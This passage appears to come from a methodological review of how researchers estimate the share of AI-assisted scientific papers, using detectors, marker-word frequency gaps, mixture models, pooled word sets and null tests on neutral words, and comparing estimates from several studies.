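Changes like these can create false trends. Suppose 30% of abstracts are AI-assisted in each of two successive years, but everyone switches from GPT-5 to Muse-Glimmer in between. The flagged share would fall from 28% to 6% at the sensitivities Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram. Real swings should be smaller because authors use a mixture of models. Updates to the detector can have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues ran Pangram on the original source files of maths-heavy papers and found that version 3.3.2 caught 58% of generated prose, while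 version 4 caught 80%. Researchers who want to measure a trend should therefore rescan every year's documents with the same version, and estimate the sensitivity separately for the models in use each year.

### Counting a population and accusing an author

A detector can give an accurate estimate of prevalence even when it is too unreliable to justify accusing any one author. Suppose a detector is known to flag 90% of assisted papers and 10% of unaided ones, and that 300 of 1,000 papers are assisted. It flags 270 of these and 70 of the other 700, or 34% of all papers. The formula then gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 30%, which is the true share. But about one in five of the flagged papers was written without AI, and the formula corrects the total without identifying which papers those are.

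A detector can also be reliable when it flags a single document but give a count that is far too low. Pangram flagged only one in 5,000 of the human *PNAS* abstracts, so a flag on such an abstract is strong evidence that it was written with a model's help. But if every author who used a model used Muse-Glimmer, the flagged share would be only a fifth of the prevalence. Accusing an author requires a very low false-positive rate, but researchers can correct a count for a high one if they know what it is.

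Even a low false-positive rate produces many mistakes when a detector checks enough documents. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean about 75 wrongful accusations if people had written them all. The average rate can also understate the risk to a particular author. A scientist whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged on paper after paper, so a second or third flag would add little evidence of AI use.

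Even a correct flag can't show whether the author broke a rule. Many journals allow authors to polish their language with AI, and Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had a model improve. The researchers recommend that institutions look at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation before deciding anything. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise advise reporting overall trends rather than confident claims about single documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88% of 1,000 news articles, but GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 that Pangram had labelled as AI-written.

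## Estimating a share from changes in word frequency

Researchers can also estimate prevalence without judging any single document. They count how often certain words appear in a collection of papers, estimate how often those words would have appeared if nobody had used a language model, and infer from the difference how many papers were written or edited with one. If "underscore" normally appears in 5,000 of every 100,000 papers and now appears in 15,000, something has added the word to about 10,000 of them.

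This works because models have changed the frequency of a small number of words by a large amount. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) fitted a trend to each word's yearly frequency, with a break at 2022, and found that models had affected slightly over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in its dataset. The words that became rarer were mostly short and plain, such as "good" and "happen". The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics, and they appeared in both the abstracts and the main text of papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) tracked 12 terms across six scholarly databases and reports that the best-known marker words increased by about 1,500% for "delve", 1,000% for "underscore" and 700% for "intricate".

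To estimate the share of AI-assisted papers from a rise like this, researchers need two numbers they can't observe. The first is the baseline, which is how often the word would appear today if nobody used a model. The second is how often the word appears in papers that a model helped write. All the main methods get the baseline from papers written before ChatGPT. They differ mostly in how they handle the second number, and this difference accounts for much of the spread in their results.

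### The frequency gap

The simplest method doesn't use the second number and gives only a lower bound. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted it from studies of excess mortality. During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians compared the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years and counted the surplus, without determining the cause of each death. To do the same with words, Kobak and his colleagues took 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and recorded which words each one contained. For each of 26,657 reasonably common words, they drew a straight line through its frequency in 2021 and 2022 and extended it to 2024. They left 2023 out of the fit because language models might already have affected it.

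Observed and expected word frequencies can be compared in two ways. The ratio of observed to expected frequency identifies the most conspicuous words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected and "underscores" in nearly 14 times as many, but both were rare to begin with. Subtracting the expected frequency from the observed one is more useful for estimating prevalence. "Potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If models caused that increase, they must have been used in writing at least 5.2% of all abstracts.

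Word use changes even without AI, so the team ran the same analysis on every year from 2013. "Ebola" jumped in 2015 and "zika" in 2017, yet no word had a gap above one percentage point in any year from 2013 to 2019. During the pandemic, up to 190 words had unusual surpluses in a single year, compared with 454 in 2024. The pandemic words were nearly all about its subject matter, such as "remdesivir" and "respiratory". The 2024 words were nearly all matters of style, and two thirds of the 379 style words were verbs. It is hard to think of a discovery that would make thousands of researchers write "showcasing" in the way that a new disease can make them write "coronavirus".

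Counting a single word misses every assisted abstract that doesn't contain it, so the team combined words and counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6%. A set of ten common ones, including "crucial", "insights", "notably" and "within", gave 13.4%. The average, 13.5%, became the headline figure for 2024. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this meant at least 200,000 papers. The researchers had adjusted each set to make its gap as large as possible, which makes the agreement between the two somewhat less impressive. Still, the sets had no words in common, and chance would be unlikely to produce nearly the same gap in both.

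Kobak and colleagues suspected that the true share was much higher. The gap was far above average in some groups of papers, reaching 41% for computational papers from China. The researchers reasoned that authors in these groups might use models no more than others do, but leave in more of the words that models overuse. If so, the highest gaps, which they put at above 30%, would be a better guide to how much everyone else uses models.

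Gray applied a similar method to full texts in Dimensions, a database covering all fields. He found each word's fastest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 and assumed that its use would have grown at that rate in both 2023 and 2024. He counted any papers above that level as surplus. For instance, "additionally" had never grown by more than 9% in a year, then grew by 20% and 39% in those two years. The baseline is cautious because it treats a word's fastest growth before ChatGPT as normal. He also used only words that authors had not started to avoid after the press named them as signs of AI.

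The largest surplus came from papers containing at least two of eight words, among them "crucial", "pivotal" and "valuable". There were about 731,000 more of these in 2024 than expected, or 12.2% of all papers. Gray concluded that models had helped with more than 10% of the year's papers. As a control, he ran the same search with "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect models to overuse. The surplus was 0.6% for papers with at least one colour and slightly below zero for papers with two, so a change in how Dimensions indexes its texts can't explain the result.

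The surplus in Gray's search also depends heavily on the length of the text. The eight words that gave a surplus of 12.2% in full papers gave only 1.4% in titles and abstracts, which are rarely long enough to contain two of them. In a long text, even one word and its variants can give a sizeable bound. Gray cites a study of full texts in which "underscore" and its variants had an excess of around 16% in 2024.

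The 13.5% and 12.2% figures both come from methods that miss many assisted papers, and both are for 2024, when far fewer people used models than now. Kobak and colleagues offer their figure only as a lower bound, while Gray considers more than 10% a plausible overall estimate for that year.

### The mixture model

James Zou's group at Stanford tried to measure the second number by experiment. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite old papers, compared the word frequencies of the rewrites with those of the human originals, and looked for the mix of the two that best matched new papers.

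In a simplified example with one word, "intricate" appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 11 of every 1,000 that a model writes. If it appears in three of every 1,000 sentences in new papers, then the model wrote a fifth of the sentences in those papers, because a mix of four human sentences to every model sentence gives a rate of (4 × 1 + 1 × 11) / 5 = 3 per 1,000.

The full method does this for the whole vocabulary at once. Let P(x) be the probability that a person's sentence would contain the particular words found in sentence x, and Q(x) the same probability for a model's sentence. If a share α of the sentences in a collection are the model's, the probability of finding x there is

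D(x) = (1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

To compute P(x), the program goes through each word in the vocabulary. If the word is in the sentence, the program takes the share of human sentences that contain it. If not, it takes the share that lack it. It multiplies these shares together, as if the words occurred independently. It computes Q(x) the same way from the model's sentences. Finally, it finds the value of α that makes all the observed sentences together most probable, without classifying any individual sentence as human or model-written.

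The researchers needed realistic examples of model-written text. A model given only a title invents results, so its words may differ from a real paper's because the content is different, not because the style is. To avoid this, they had the model reduce each real paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from the outline. The two versions had almost the same content and differed mostly in wording. To test their estimates, the researchers mixed known proportions of model-written sentences, from 0% to 25%, into papers from 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Every estimate was within 3.5 percentage points of the true proportion.

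They then applied the method to samples from 1.1 million papers dated up to September 2024. In that month, the estimated share of model-written or heavily reworded sentences in abstracts was 22.5% in computer science, 18.0% in electrical engineering, 8.9% in a group of *Nature*-branded journals and 7.7% in mathematics. For November 2022, when the true share must have been close to zero, the method gave estimates of 2.4% to 3.4% for these groups, so the September 2024 figures are probably a few points too high.

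These estimates are shares of sentences, and they leave out most of the grammar correction that the broad definition of AI assistance includes. When Liang and colleagues had a model just proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point. The method's results should therefore be lower than a count of papers with any AI assistance. The researchers also found that the method overestimates small shares and underestimates large ones.

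A more serious weakness is that the estimate depends on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it. In the "intricate" example, a different model or a gentler instruction might have put the word into only six of every 1,000 sentences. The same new papers would then imply a share of (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 40%, twice the first answer. Holzwarth and colleagues point to a similar gap between two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. The Stanford group estimated 18%, and Geng and Trotta estimated 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of models and prompts, but part of it may come from the unit, since the first figure is a share of sentences and Gray describes the second as a share of abstracts.

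The problem has grown as authors have started using more models. *Beyond Via* (2026) had several models rewrite 2,000 real abstracts and write titles for them, and found that each tended to use different words. Some models, for instance, used "via" especially often in titles, and the word became more common in the titles of real preprints from 2025. To choose the right training text, researchers would have to know which models scientists used in a given month and what they typed, and nobody has records of that.

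Even so, the mixture model can show a trend. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied it to the adjectives in the abstracts of 5.2 million journal papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They also counted abstracts containing at least one of 110 keywords. The two measures rose together, with a correlation of 0.94, which is decent evidence that both follow the same change. It is weak evidence that the estimated level is right, because two series can correlate almost perfectly even if one is always half of the other.

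### Counting how densely a paper uses marker words

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler scored each paper by how often it used marker words, whereas most word counts record only whether a document contains one. He used a list of 228 words that had become much more common after 2022 and analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS between 2020 and 2025. He estimates that 12% of articles from 2023 and 57% of those from 2025 show a language model's influence. Holzwarth and colleagues list his estimate for 2024 as 36%.

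In long texts, a rate is more informative than mere presence. Almost any 8,000-word article will contain "crucial" or "additionally", but one that uses such words 20 times is unusual. The rates also differed greatly among the affected articles, which Siler takes to mean that models had only touched up some of them and had written others mostly or entirely.

The method compares the distribution of marker-word rates across papers before and after 2022, and takes the part of the new distribution that does not overlap with the old one as the share of AI-assisted papers. Suppose 70% of unassisted papers have a low rate of marker words, 25% a medium rate and 5% a high rate, while the figures for assisted papers are 20%, 40% and 40%. If 60% of all papers are assisted, then 40% of all papers will have a low rate, 34% a medium rate and 26% a high rate. The old and new distributions overlap by 40 +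 25 + 5 = 70%, so the method estimates that 30% of papers are assisted, which is half the true share.

The shortfall arises because many assisted papers use marker words no more often than some people do without AI. The overlap would give the right share only if human and assisted papers never used these words at the same rate. Holzwarth and colleagues make this objection to Siler's figures and conclude that 57% is too low. The size of the error depends on how much the two groups' rates overlap, which can't be measured directly from the data.

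### Pooling words until the bound is tight

Kobak, Holzwarth and González-Márquez then started from a mixture equation but avoided guessing how authors use models. They analyzed 1,194,287 biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts. Their marker words were the 379 style words from the earlier study of abstracts.

Let π again be the prevalence. Let q be the share of documents that contain a given marker word now, p the share that would contain it if nobody used a model, and m the share of assisted documents that contain it. The documents with the word come from the unaided group and the assisted group, so

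q = (1 − π)p + πm

Subtracting p from both sides gives q − p = π(m − p), and therefore

π = (q − p) / (m − p)

This is the detector correction in another form. A marker word is in effect a very crude detector, with a false-positive rate of p and a sensitivity of m. The researchers can estimate p by extending the word's trend from 2018–2022, but they can't observe m. They do know that it cannot exceed 1, because no word can appear in more than all of the assisted documents. Replacing m with 1 makes the denominator as large as it can be and the result as small as it can be, so

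π ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For example, 50% of abstracts in December 2025 contained the word "these", while the trend from earlier years predicted 33%. The difference gives a lower bound of 17% on the share of AI-assisted abstracts. The new formula divides that difference by the share of abstracts expected not to contain the word (0.17 / 0.67), which gives 25%.

The extra eight points come from AI-edited abstracts in which "these" would have appeared anyway. Editing them doesn't raise the count, so the gap doesn't include them. Only the other 67% of abstracts could gain the word, and a quarter of those did. If models edited exactly 25% of abstracts and all of the edited ones contained "these", the total would be 0.75 × 33% + 25%, or almost exactly the observed 50%. If only two thirds of the edited abstracts contained the word, the prevalence would have to be about 50% to produce the same total.

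The same correction changes the order of Gray's results. He found one of the smallest surpluses, 5.9% of papers in 2024, for the set "potential", "significant" and "these". But at least one of these words would have appeared in about 62% of papers anyway. Dividing 5.9% by the remaining 38% gives a lower bound of about 16%, which is higher than the 12.2% from the set with the largest surplus.

The 25% bound may still be far below the true share, because m is usually well below 1 for any single word. Counting documents that contain at least one word from a set can raise the bound. As the set grows, nearly every assisted document contains at least one of the words, so m approaches 1 and the bound approaches the true share. The choice of words matters, though. The 200 rarest marker words gave a bound of only 11% for abstracts in December 2025, less than half of what "these" gave alone, because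 most assisted abstracts contain none of them.

Pooling too many common words makes the result unreliable, because nearly every unaided document then contains at least one of them, so p also approaches 1 and the formula divides one tiny number by another. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore ranked the words by frequency and tried a series of sets, each extending further into the common words. They discarded any set whose result had a standard error above 2.5 percentage points and kept the highest bound that remained. Almost every document contained a marker word from that set, so they treated the bound as an estimate of the prevalence itself.

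A small gap in word frequency can imply a large share of AI-assisted papers. To compare countries, the researchers used a set of 251 marker words, at least one of which appeared in 83% of full papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, a gap of only 12 points. But if 17% of papers would have had none of these words without AI, and only 5% still have none, then about 70% of the papers that would have had none now have at least one. The researchers' own estimate, which allows for the earlier trend, is 68%. The result depends heavily on the few papers without any marker words.

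The procedure was tested on simulated data with a known share of assisted documents, which varied from 0% to 100%. The simulation had 100,000 documents a year and 500 marker words, each between 1.5 and 6 times as common in assisted documents as in unaided ones. The procedure's estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share, while the largest frequency gap was far below it. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works and that picking the highest bound does not inflate the result much. But the simulation had no drift in how people write, and every assisted document used marker words at the same raised rates. Real papers include many that a model barely changed, and some of those will have gained no marker words.

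The researchers call their method "assumption-free". It makes no assumptions about how scientists use models, but it does assume, as they acknowledge, that the old trend would have continued in a straight line for three years. Saad and Ting challenge the full-text figure because of this assumption and because a yes-or-no count treats a 200-word abstract the same as a 15,000-word monograph.

If the baseline is right, the results are far higher than any reported before. In December 2025, 89% of full papers and 68% of abstracts showed signs of language model use. The figures for all of 2025 were lower, at 77% and 53%, because use kept growing during the year. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) reports that Kobak at first thought the team had made a mistake and accepted the numbers only after repeated checks. Other researchers told 王 that such high use was plausible but might not hold for the literature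 as a whole.

The 89% describes standard experimental papers in biology and medicine, so it can't be transferred to mathematics or history. The archive contains only open-access papers, and the team kept only those in English with an Introduction, Methods, Results and Discussion. These rules reduced 7.1 million papers to 1.6 million, and the team then dropped those from before 2017. Three large multidisciplinary journals, *Scientific Reports*, *Nature Communications* and *PLoS ONE*, supplied about a sixth of the final set.

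### Differences between the sections of a paper

Holzwarth and colleagues also used the full texts to see where in a paper authors use models. Longer sections are more likely to contain a marker word, so the team ran the analysis twice, once on whole sections and once on random 255-word passages. The figures are for December 2025.

| Section | Median length in words | Whole section | Passage of 255 words |
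|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |

In text of equal length, signs of model use are about twice as common in Discussions as in Methods. Liang and colleagues used their own method and found a similar pattern in computer science, where abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions had more model-written sentences than methods and experiments sections. The two results agree even though the methods have different weaknesses and the data come from different fields.

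The obvious explanation is that authors want more help with argument and summary than with a list of reagents and settings, but some of the difference may come from the measurement method. A model polishing a description of a centrifuge would rarely add "crucial" or "insights", so m is probably lower in Methods, and the bound would miss more of the assistance there. The 32% is best read as a lower bound for Methods passages, and the true ratio between the two sections could be smaller than two to one.

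The figures for Methods also suggest how assistance is spread among papers. A typical Methods section is five passages long. If 32% of passages were assisted and these were scattered at random, about 85% of sections would contain at least one. If authors ran either the whole section through a model or none of it, only 32% would. The estimate of 54% is between the two. Some authors seem to use a model on most of the section, others on a paragraph or two, and nearly half show no sign of using one there.

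In recent biomedical papers, an estimated 40% of passages drawn at random from the main text had detectable traces of a language model, compared with 89% of the papers they came from.

### The estimates side by side

For 2024 alone, estimates of the share of AI-assisted papers range from 12% to 52%. Differences in formula and text length explain most of that range. Kobak's first method gave 13.5% for biomedical abstracts, and his later one gave 31%. The estimate rose mainly because the later formula counts AI-assisted abstracts that would have contained a marker word anyway, though the later study also used abstracts from PubMed Central instead of all of PubMed. The figure rises from 31% for abstracts to 52% for full papers, because a longer text gives authors more places to use a model. Siler's 36% is also for full papers, but it covers a wider range of fields and comes from a method that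 probably undercounts.

The table lists the main results by date. "At least" marks figures that the researchers present only as lower bounds.

| Period | Papers | What the figure counts | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four publishers, all fields | Full papers | Distribution overlap | 12% |
| January 2024 | Computer science preprints | Abstracts | Mixture model | 35% |
| February 2024 | Computer science preprints | Sentences in abstracts | Mixture model | 18% |
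| September 2024 | Computer science preprints | Sentences in abstracts | Mixture model | 22.5% |
| September 2024 | Mathematics preprints | Sentences in abstracts | Mixture model | 7.7% |
| 2024 | PubMed, biomedical | Abstracts | Frequency gap | At least 13.5% |
| 2024 | Dimensions, all fields | Full papers | Surplus over fastest past growth | More than 10% |
| 2024 | Four publishers, all fields | Full papers | Distribution overlap | 36% |
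| 2024 | PubMed Central, biomedical | Abstracts | Pooled marker words | 31% |
| 2024 | PubMed Central, biomedical | Full papers | Pooled marker words | 52% |
| 2025 | Four publishers, all fields | Full papers | Distribution overlap | 57% |
| 2025 | PubMed Central, biomedical | Full papers | Pooled marker words | 77% |
| December 2025 | PubMed Central, biomedical | Abstracts | Pooled marker words | 68% |
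| December 2025 | PubMed Central, biomedical | Full papers | Pooled marker words | 89% |

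## Testing the baseline: how often the words would appear without AI

Since November 2022, nobody has been able to observe how scientists would write without chatbots. Every estimate based on word counts therefore depends on an assumed baseline, and collecting more papers doesn't make that assumption more reliable. Suppose 30% of papers contain a marker word. If 20% would have contained it anyway, Holzwarth and colleagues' formula gives an estimate that at least 12.5% of papers are AI-assisted. If 25% would have contained it anyway, the lower bound drops to 6.7%.

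Scientific vocabulary was changing before ChatGPT and would have kept changing without it. In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, the blogger telescoper (2026), who edits an astronomy journal, objects that Saad and Ting seem to attribute every change after 2022 to language models, and asks for a comparison of 2006–2010 with 2011–2015 as a control. The objection isn't quite fair, because Saad and Ting's main estimate assumes that earlier trends continued, but the control would be well worth running.

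Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues ran a control of this kind in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), using papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. They trained a classifier to tell 2021–23 papers from 2024–26 papers using only function words such as "of" and "across", which reveal little about a paper's subject. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The same procedure scored only 0.58 when they split papers from 2011–16 at 2014, so the recent change was unusually large.

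Some of the change began too early for ChatGPT to have started it. Words in CHI papers began getting longer in the 2021 and 2022 proceedings, and authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020. The share of titles containing at least one of 15 verbs now associated with AI had a median of 1.6% from 1990 to 2018, then reached 6.0% in 2021 and 14.7% in 2025. A researcher who fixed the baseline at its 2018 level would attribute all of that rise to AI, including the part that came before ChatGPT.

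Changes in subject matter also move the baseline. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT and found that 13% of words had changed significantly in frequency. Some of these, such as "prompt", became more common because the research had changed. To separate topic from style, they had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and checked which words changed both between the two periods and between the original and improved passages.

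### Saad and Ting's model

Saad and Ting made the most thorough attempt so far to deal with the missing baseline. They studied 207,111 astronomy papers first posted between January 2015 and June 2026. After removing abstracts, references, tables and mathematics, they counted 38 marker words, from rare ones such as "tapestry" to common ones such as "robust". They divided the counts by text length so that a paper wouldn't look more suspicious just because it was long.

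If no language model touched a paper, its expected number of marker words is its length times the baseline rate for its subfield and date. If a model did, the expected number is *e* times higher, and *e* is called the excess. When a share π of papers is assisted, marker words in the whole collection should occur at R times the baseline rate, where

R = (1 − π) + πe

R alone can't determine π and *e*, because many combinations of the two give the same R. If marker words occur at 1.5 times the baseline rate overall, a fifth of papers may use them at 3.5 times the baseline and the rest at the baseline, or all papers may use them at 1.5 times the baseline.

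To choose between such explanations, Saad and Ting needed papers they knew to be assisted. They searched every text for a sentence saying the authors had used a language model for writing, excluding mentions of the Gemini telescopes and of colleagues named Claude. They found 392 of these declared papers, none from before 2023. The declared papers use marker words at 2.6 to 6.8 times the pre-2020 rate, depending on the quarter. The program keeps *e* close to the excess in the declared papers and treats every paper from before 2020 as unassisted.

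Without the declared papers, the model fails badly. Saad and Ting ran it on ten neutral words, including "galaxy" and "redshift", and it put 57% of papers in the "assisted" group. The frequency of the neutral words had drifted a little over the years, and the model fit this drift as a slight excess in many papers. The neutral words appear in declared papers only 1.05 to 1.2 times as often as in the baseline, so anchoring the model to those papers rules out that fit.

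### The share of astronomy papers

Saad and Ting tried three baselines for the years after 2020. Their main fit continues the earlier trend, which was already rising for marker words. One alternative holds the baseline at its 2020 level, and another moves it in step with the neutral words.

The main fit gives the lowest estimates of AI use: 20% of papers in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. The 95% interval for 2025 is 46% to 62%, but it covers only statistical error. Holding the baseline fixed raises the 2025 estimate by 26 points, to 80%. All these figures include papers in which a model only fixed the grammar of one section, but miss papers in which its use left no unusual vocabulary.

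Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers declare AI assistance, or about one for every 66 papers that show signs of it. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their search had found no declaration, and none contained one. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to 2%, so the true declaration rate could be close to 3%, which would still leave about 19 of every 20 assisted papers without a declaration.

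Saad and Ting ran most of their robustness tests with a quicker, approximate fit that gives 67% for 2025, so the results should be compared with 67%, not 54%. Holding the excess constant over the years lowers the estimate to 56%. Replacing the borrowed marker words with 34 drawn from astronomy papers raises it to 80%.

The most important assumption is that declared papers contain marker words at the same rate as undeclared assisted ones. This may be wrong, because authors who admit using a model may use it differently from those who don't. If the rate in declared papers is twice as high, the estimate rises by 22 percentage points, because it takes more undeclared assisted papers to produce the same total. If the rate is half as high, the estimate falls by 4 points. The estimated share for 2025 was at least 36% in every variant.

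The figure for 2026 looks less secure. Saad and Ting report that by then marker words occurred at about 2.5 times the background rate in all papers and about 3 times that rate in declared ones. Putting these rounded figures into the formula gives (2.5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 75%, still a large majority but below the 77% to 95% interval around their estimate of 87%.

### Neutral words and longer papers

Saad and Ting also applied Holzwarth and colleagues' method to the astronomy papers. That method checks only whether a document contains a listed word, not how often. The estimate for 2025 was 47% with the 38 marker words and 51% with the ten neutral words, which should have given zero. A list of 15 common academic words, such as "considerable" and "notable", gave a similar result.

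Saad and Ting attribute this to papers getting longer. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word. A word used once every 5,000 words on average will appear in about 59% of 4,500-word papers and 72% of 6,400-word papers, even if nobody changes how they write.

A trend line fitted to earlier years accounts for some of this growth, but the formula magnifies any growth the line misses. The error is larger when most papers would contain a listed word anyway, and most astronomy papers contain at least one word like "galaxy" or "measured". If the trend predicts that 98% of papers will contain a word from the list and 99% do, the formula gives an AI-assisted share of (0.99 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 50%.

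The null test therefore shows that the method is unreliable on long astronomy papers, but not that it overestimates. The method's estimate for marker words, 47%, is lower than the 54% that Saad and Ting obtained after adjusting for paper length.

### What the null test means for biomedical papers

The 89% estimate for biomedical papers comes from the same formula, also applied to full texts, nearly all of which contain a marker word, so it could include the same kind of error. Holzwarth and colleagues could check by applying the formula to neutral words in their data, but they have not reported doing so.

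Subtracting 51% from 89% would make no sense, however, because Saad and Ting ran the test on papers from another field and with a much shorter word list. The size of the false reading depends on how much papers in the field have grown and how common the chosen words are.

Holzwarth and colleagues had also discarded sets of words that gave unstable results, a step that Saad and Ting don't mention in their account of the null test. Their analysis of 255-word passages matters more, because comparing passages of equal length prevents papers from seeming more AI-assisted just because they have grown longer. It gave 68% for Discussion sections in December 2025. Any paper that contains an assisted passage is AI-assisted, so growing length can explain at most the gap between 68% and 89%. If the baseline for the words is right, most biomedical papers from that month were AI-assisted.

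The results for individual countries also suggest that any error from length is limited. Holzwarth and colleagues used one fixed word list to estimate that 28% of British papers in 2025 were assisted, compared with 82% of Chinese ones. If length inflated every country's figure equally, the error could hardly exceed 28 points. However, that list left out some of the most common marker words, so it was probably less prone to this error than the list used for the 89% figure.

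Holzwarth and colleagues also point to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which over 70% of respondents used models for help with writing. This makes a high figure plausible, but the survey result is a share of people rather than papers, and a paper with six authors becomes AI-assisted if one of them uses a model.

Their paper came out a month before the null test, and they do not seem to have replied to the test publicly. They do acknowledge that extending the old trend in a straight line "becomes more tenuous" as the years pass.

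### Marker words that fade

Marker words also become weaker evidence of AI use over time. In Saad and Ting's main fit, they appeared in AI-assisted papers at 3.5 times the baseline rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times in 2026. Researchers who assume the excess is constant could mistake this decline for a fall in AI use.

Part of the decline probably comes from the assumed baseline. With an excess of 1.5, marker words could occur at no more than 1.5 times the baseline rate, even if every paper were assisted. But Saad and Ting put the overall rate in 2026 at about 2.5 times the background. These figures seem compatible only if the 2.5 is relative to the rate before 2020 and the baseline in the main fit has risen by about two thirds since then.

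Some of the words have become more common and others less common. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) reports the share of abstracts in journals published by MDPI that contain each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| pivotal | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| crucial | 3.5% | 5.8% | 9.9% | 7.9% |
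| underscore | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| enhance | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.9% | 11.6% |
| thus | 4.6% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |

At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 occurrences per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 over the same two years, then to 1.23 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues tested 17 published marker words and found that 11 had more than doubled by 2024, but only six were still at double their old frequency in 2026.

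Researchers disagree about why some of the words declined. Geng and Trotta (2025) argue in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that authors started avoiding them. In the abstracts of arXiv preprints, "delve", "intricate" and a few others began to fall in April 2024, just after widely cited papers had named them as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which a less-cited paper had named, kept rising. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-4o, came out in May, too late to have started the fall.

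Kosch and colleagues think it more likely that newer models stopped producing the notorious words than that authors began avoiding them. They reason that authors avoiding marker words would have avoided all of them. This argument is not very convincing, because authors can only avoid words they have heard about, but changes in the models probably did contribute to the later decline. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier models did.

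A new model's writing can differ from its predecessor's by far more than one word. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector only on abstracts that GPT-4 had rewritten, and it caught at most 0.6% of those rewritten by GPT-5 or any later OpenAI version they tested. A list of marker words compiled in 2024 could become outdated just as abruptly.

### People who pick up the words

People may also start using marker words without help from a model. Yakura and colleagues looked for this in unscripted conversation from more than 800,000 podcast episodes. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose joint frequency had closely followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44% above the estimate. By the end of the data, it was 15% below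 the estimate.

In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) likewise found that words associated with AI had become more common in unscripted speech, while increases and decreases among comparison words roughly balanced out. But it cautions that models may be amplifying changes that had already begun.

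If people's own writing has become more like that of models, the true baseline is higher than the old trend predicts and the estimates are too high. For example, if marker words occur at 1.5 times the expected rate across all papers and at 3.5 times the expected rate in assisted papers, the estimated share of assisted papers is 20%. If people's own use of those words had risen by 10%, the true share would be about 17%, and if it had risen by 40%, only about 5%.

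A rise of 40% across a whole list of words seems unlikely. "Delve" was an extreme case, and "underscore" became less common in podcasts while its use in papers rose sharply. Some authors also avoid the best-known marker words, which lowers the baseline. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but believe both are smaller than the direct effect of editing with a model.

### Checks on an estimate

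Researchers should run their whole procedure on neutral words, as Gray did with the names of three colours, and report any AI use it appears to find. The neutral words should be about as common as the markers, because the size of the error depends on how many documents contain a word. At CHI, five common connectives stayed between 0.76 and 1.03 times their earlier frequency, while most marker words more than doubled. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news articles but matched comparison words had not. These frequency comparisons are encouraging, but only a test of the full calculation can reveal an error like the 51%.

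Researchers should also simulate a known share of assisted papers in old data and check whether the method recovers it. Saad and Ting took real papers from before 2020, raised the marker counts in 5% to 75% of them, and then ran their program. When the excess was 2.5 or more, the estimates were within two or three percentage points of the truth. At 1.5, the level they found for 2026, the average error was up to six points for shares of 15% or more, and single estimates scattered by up to eight. Those simulations included declared papers, and the results were much more erratic without them. Saad and Ting gave the program the correct baseline, as Holzwarth and colleagues did in their simulation, so neither test shows how a wrong baseline would affect the estimates.

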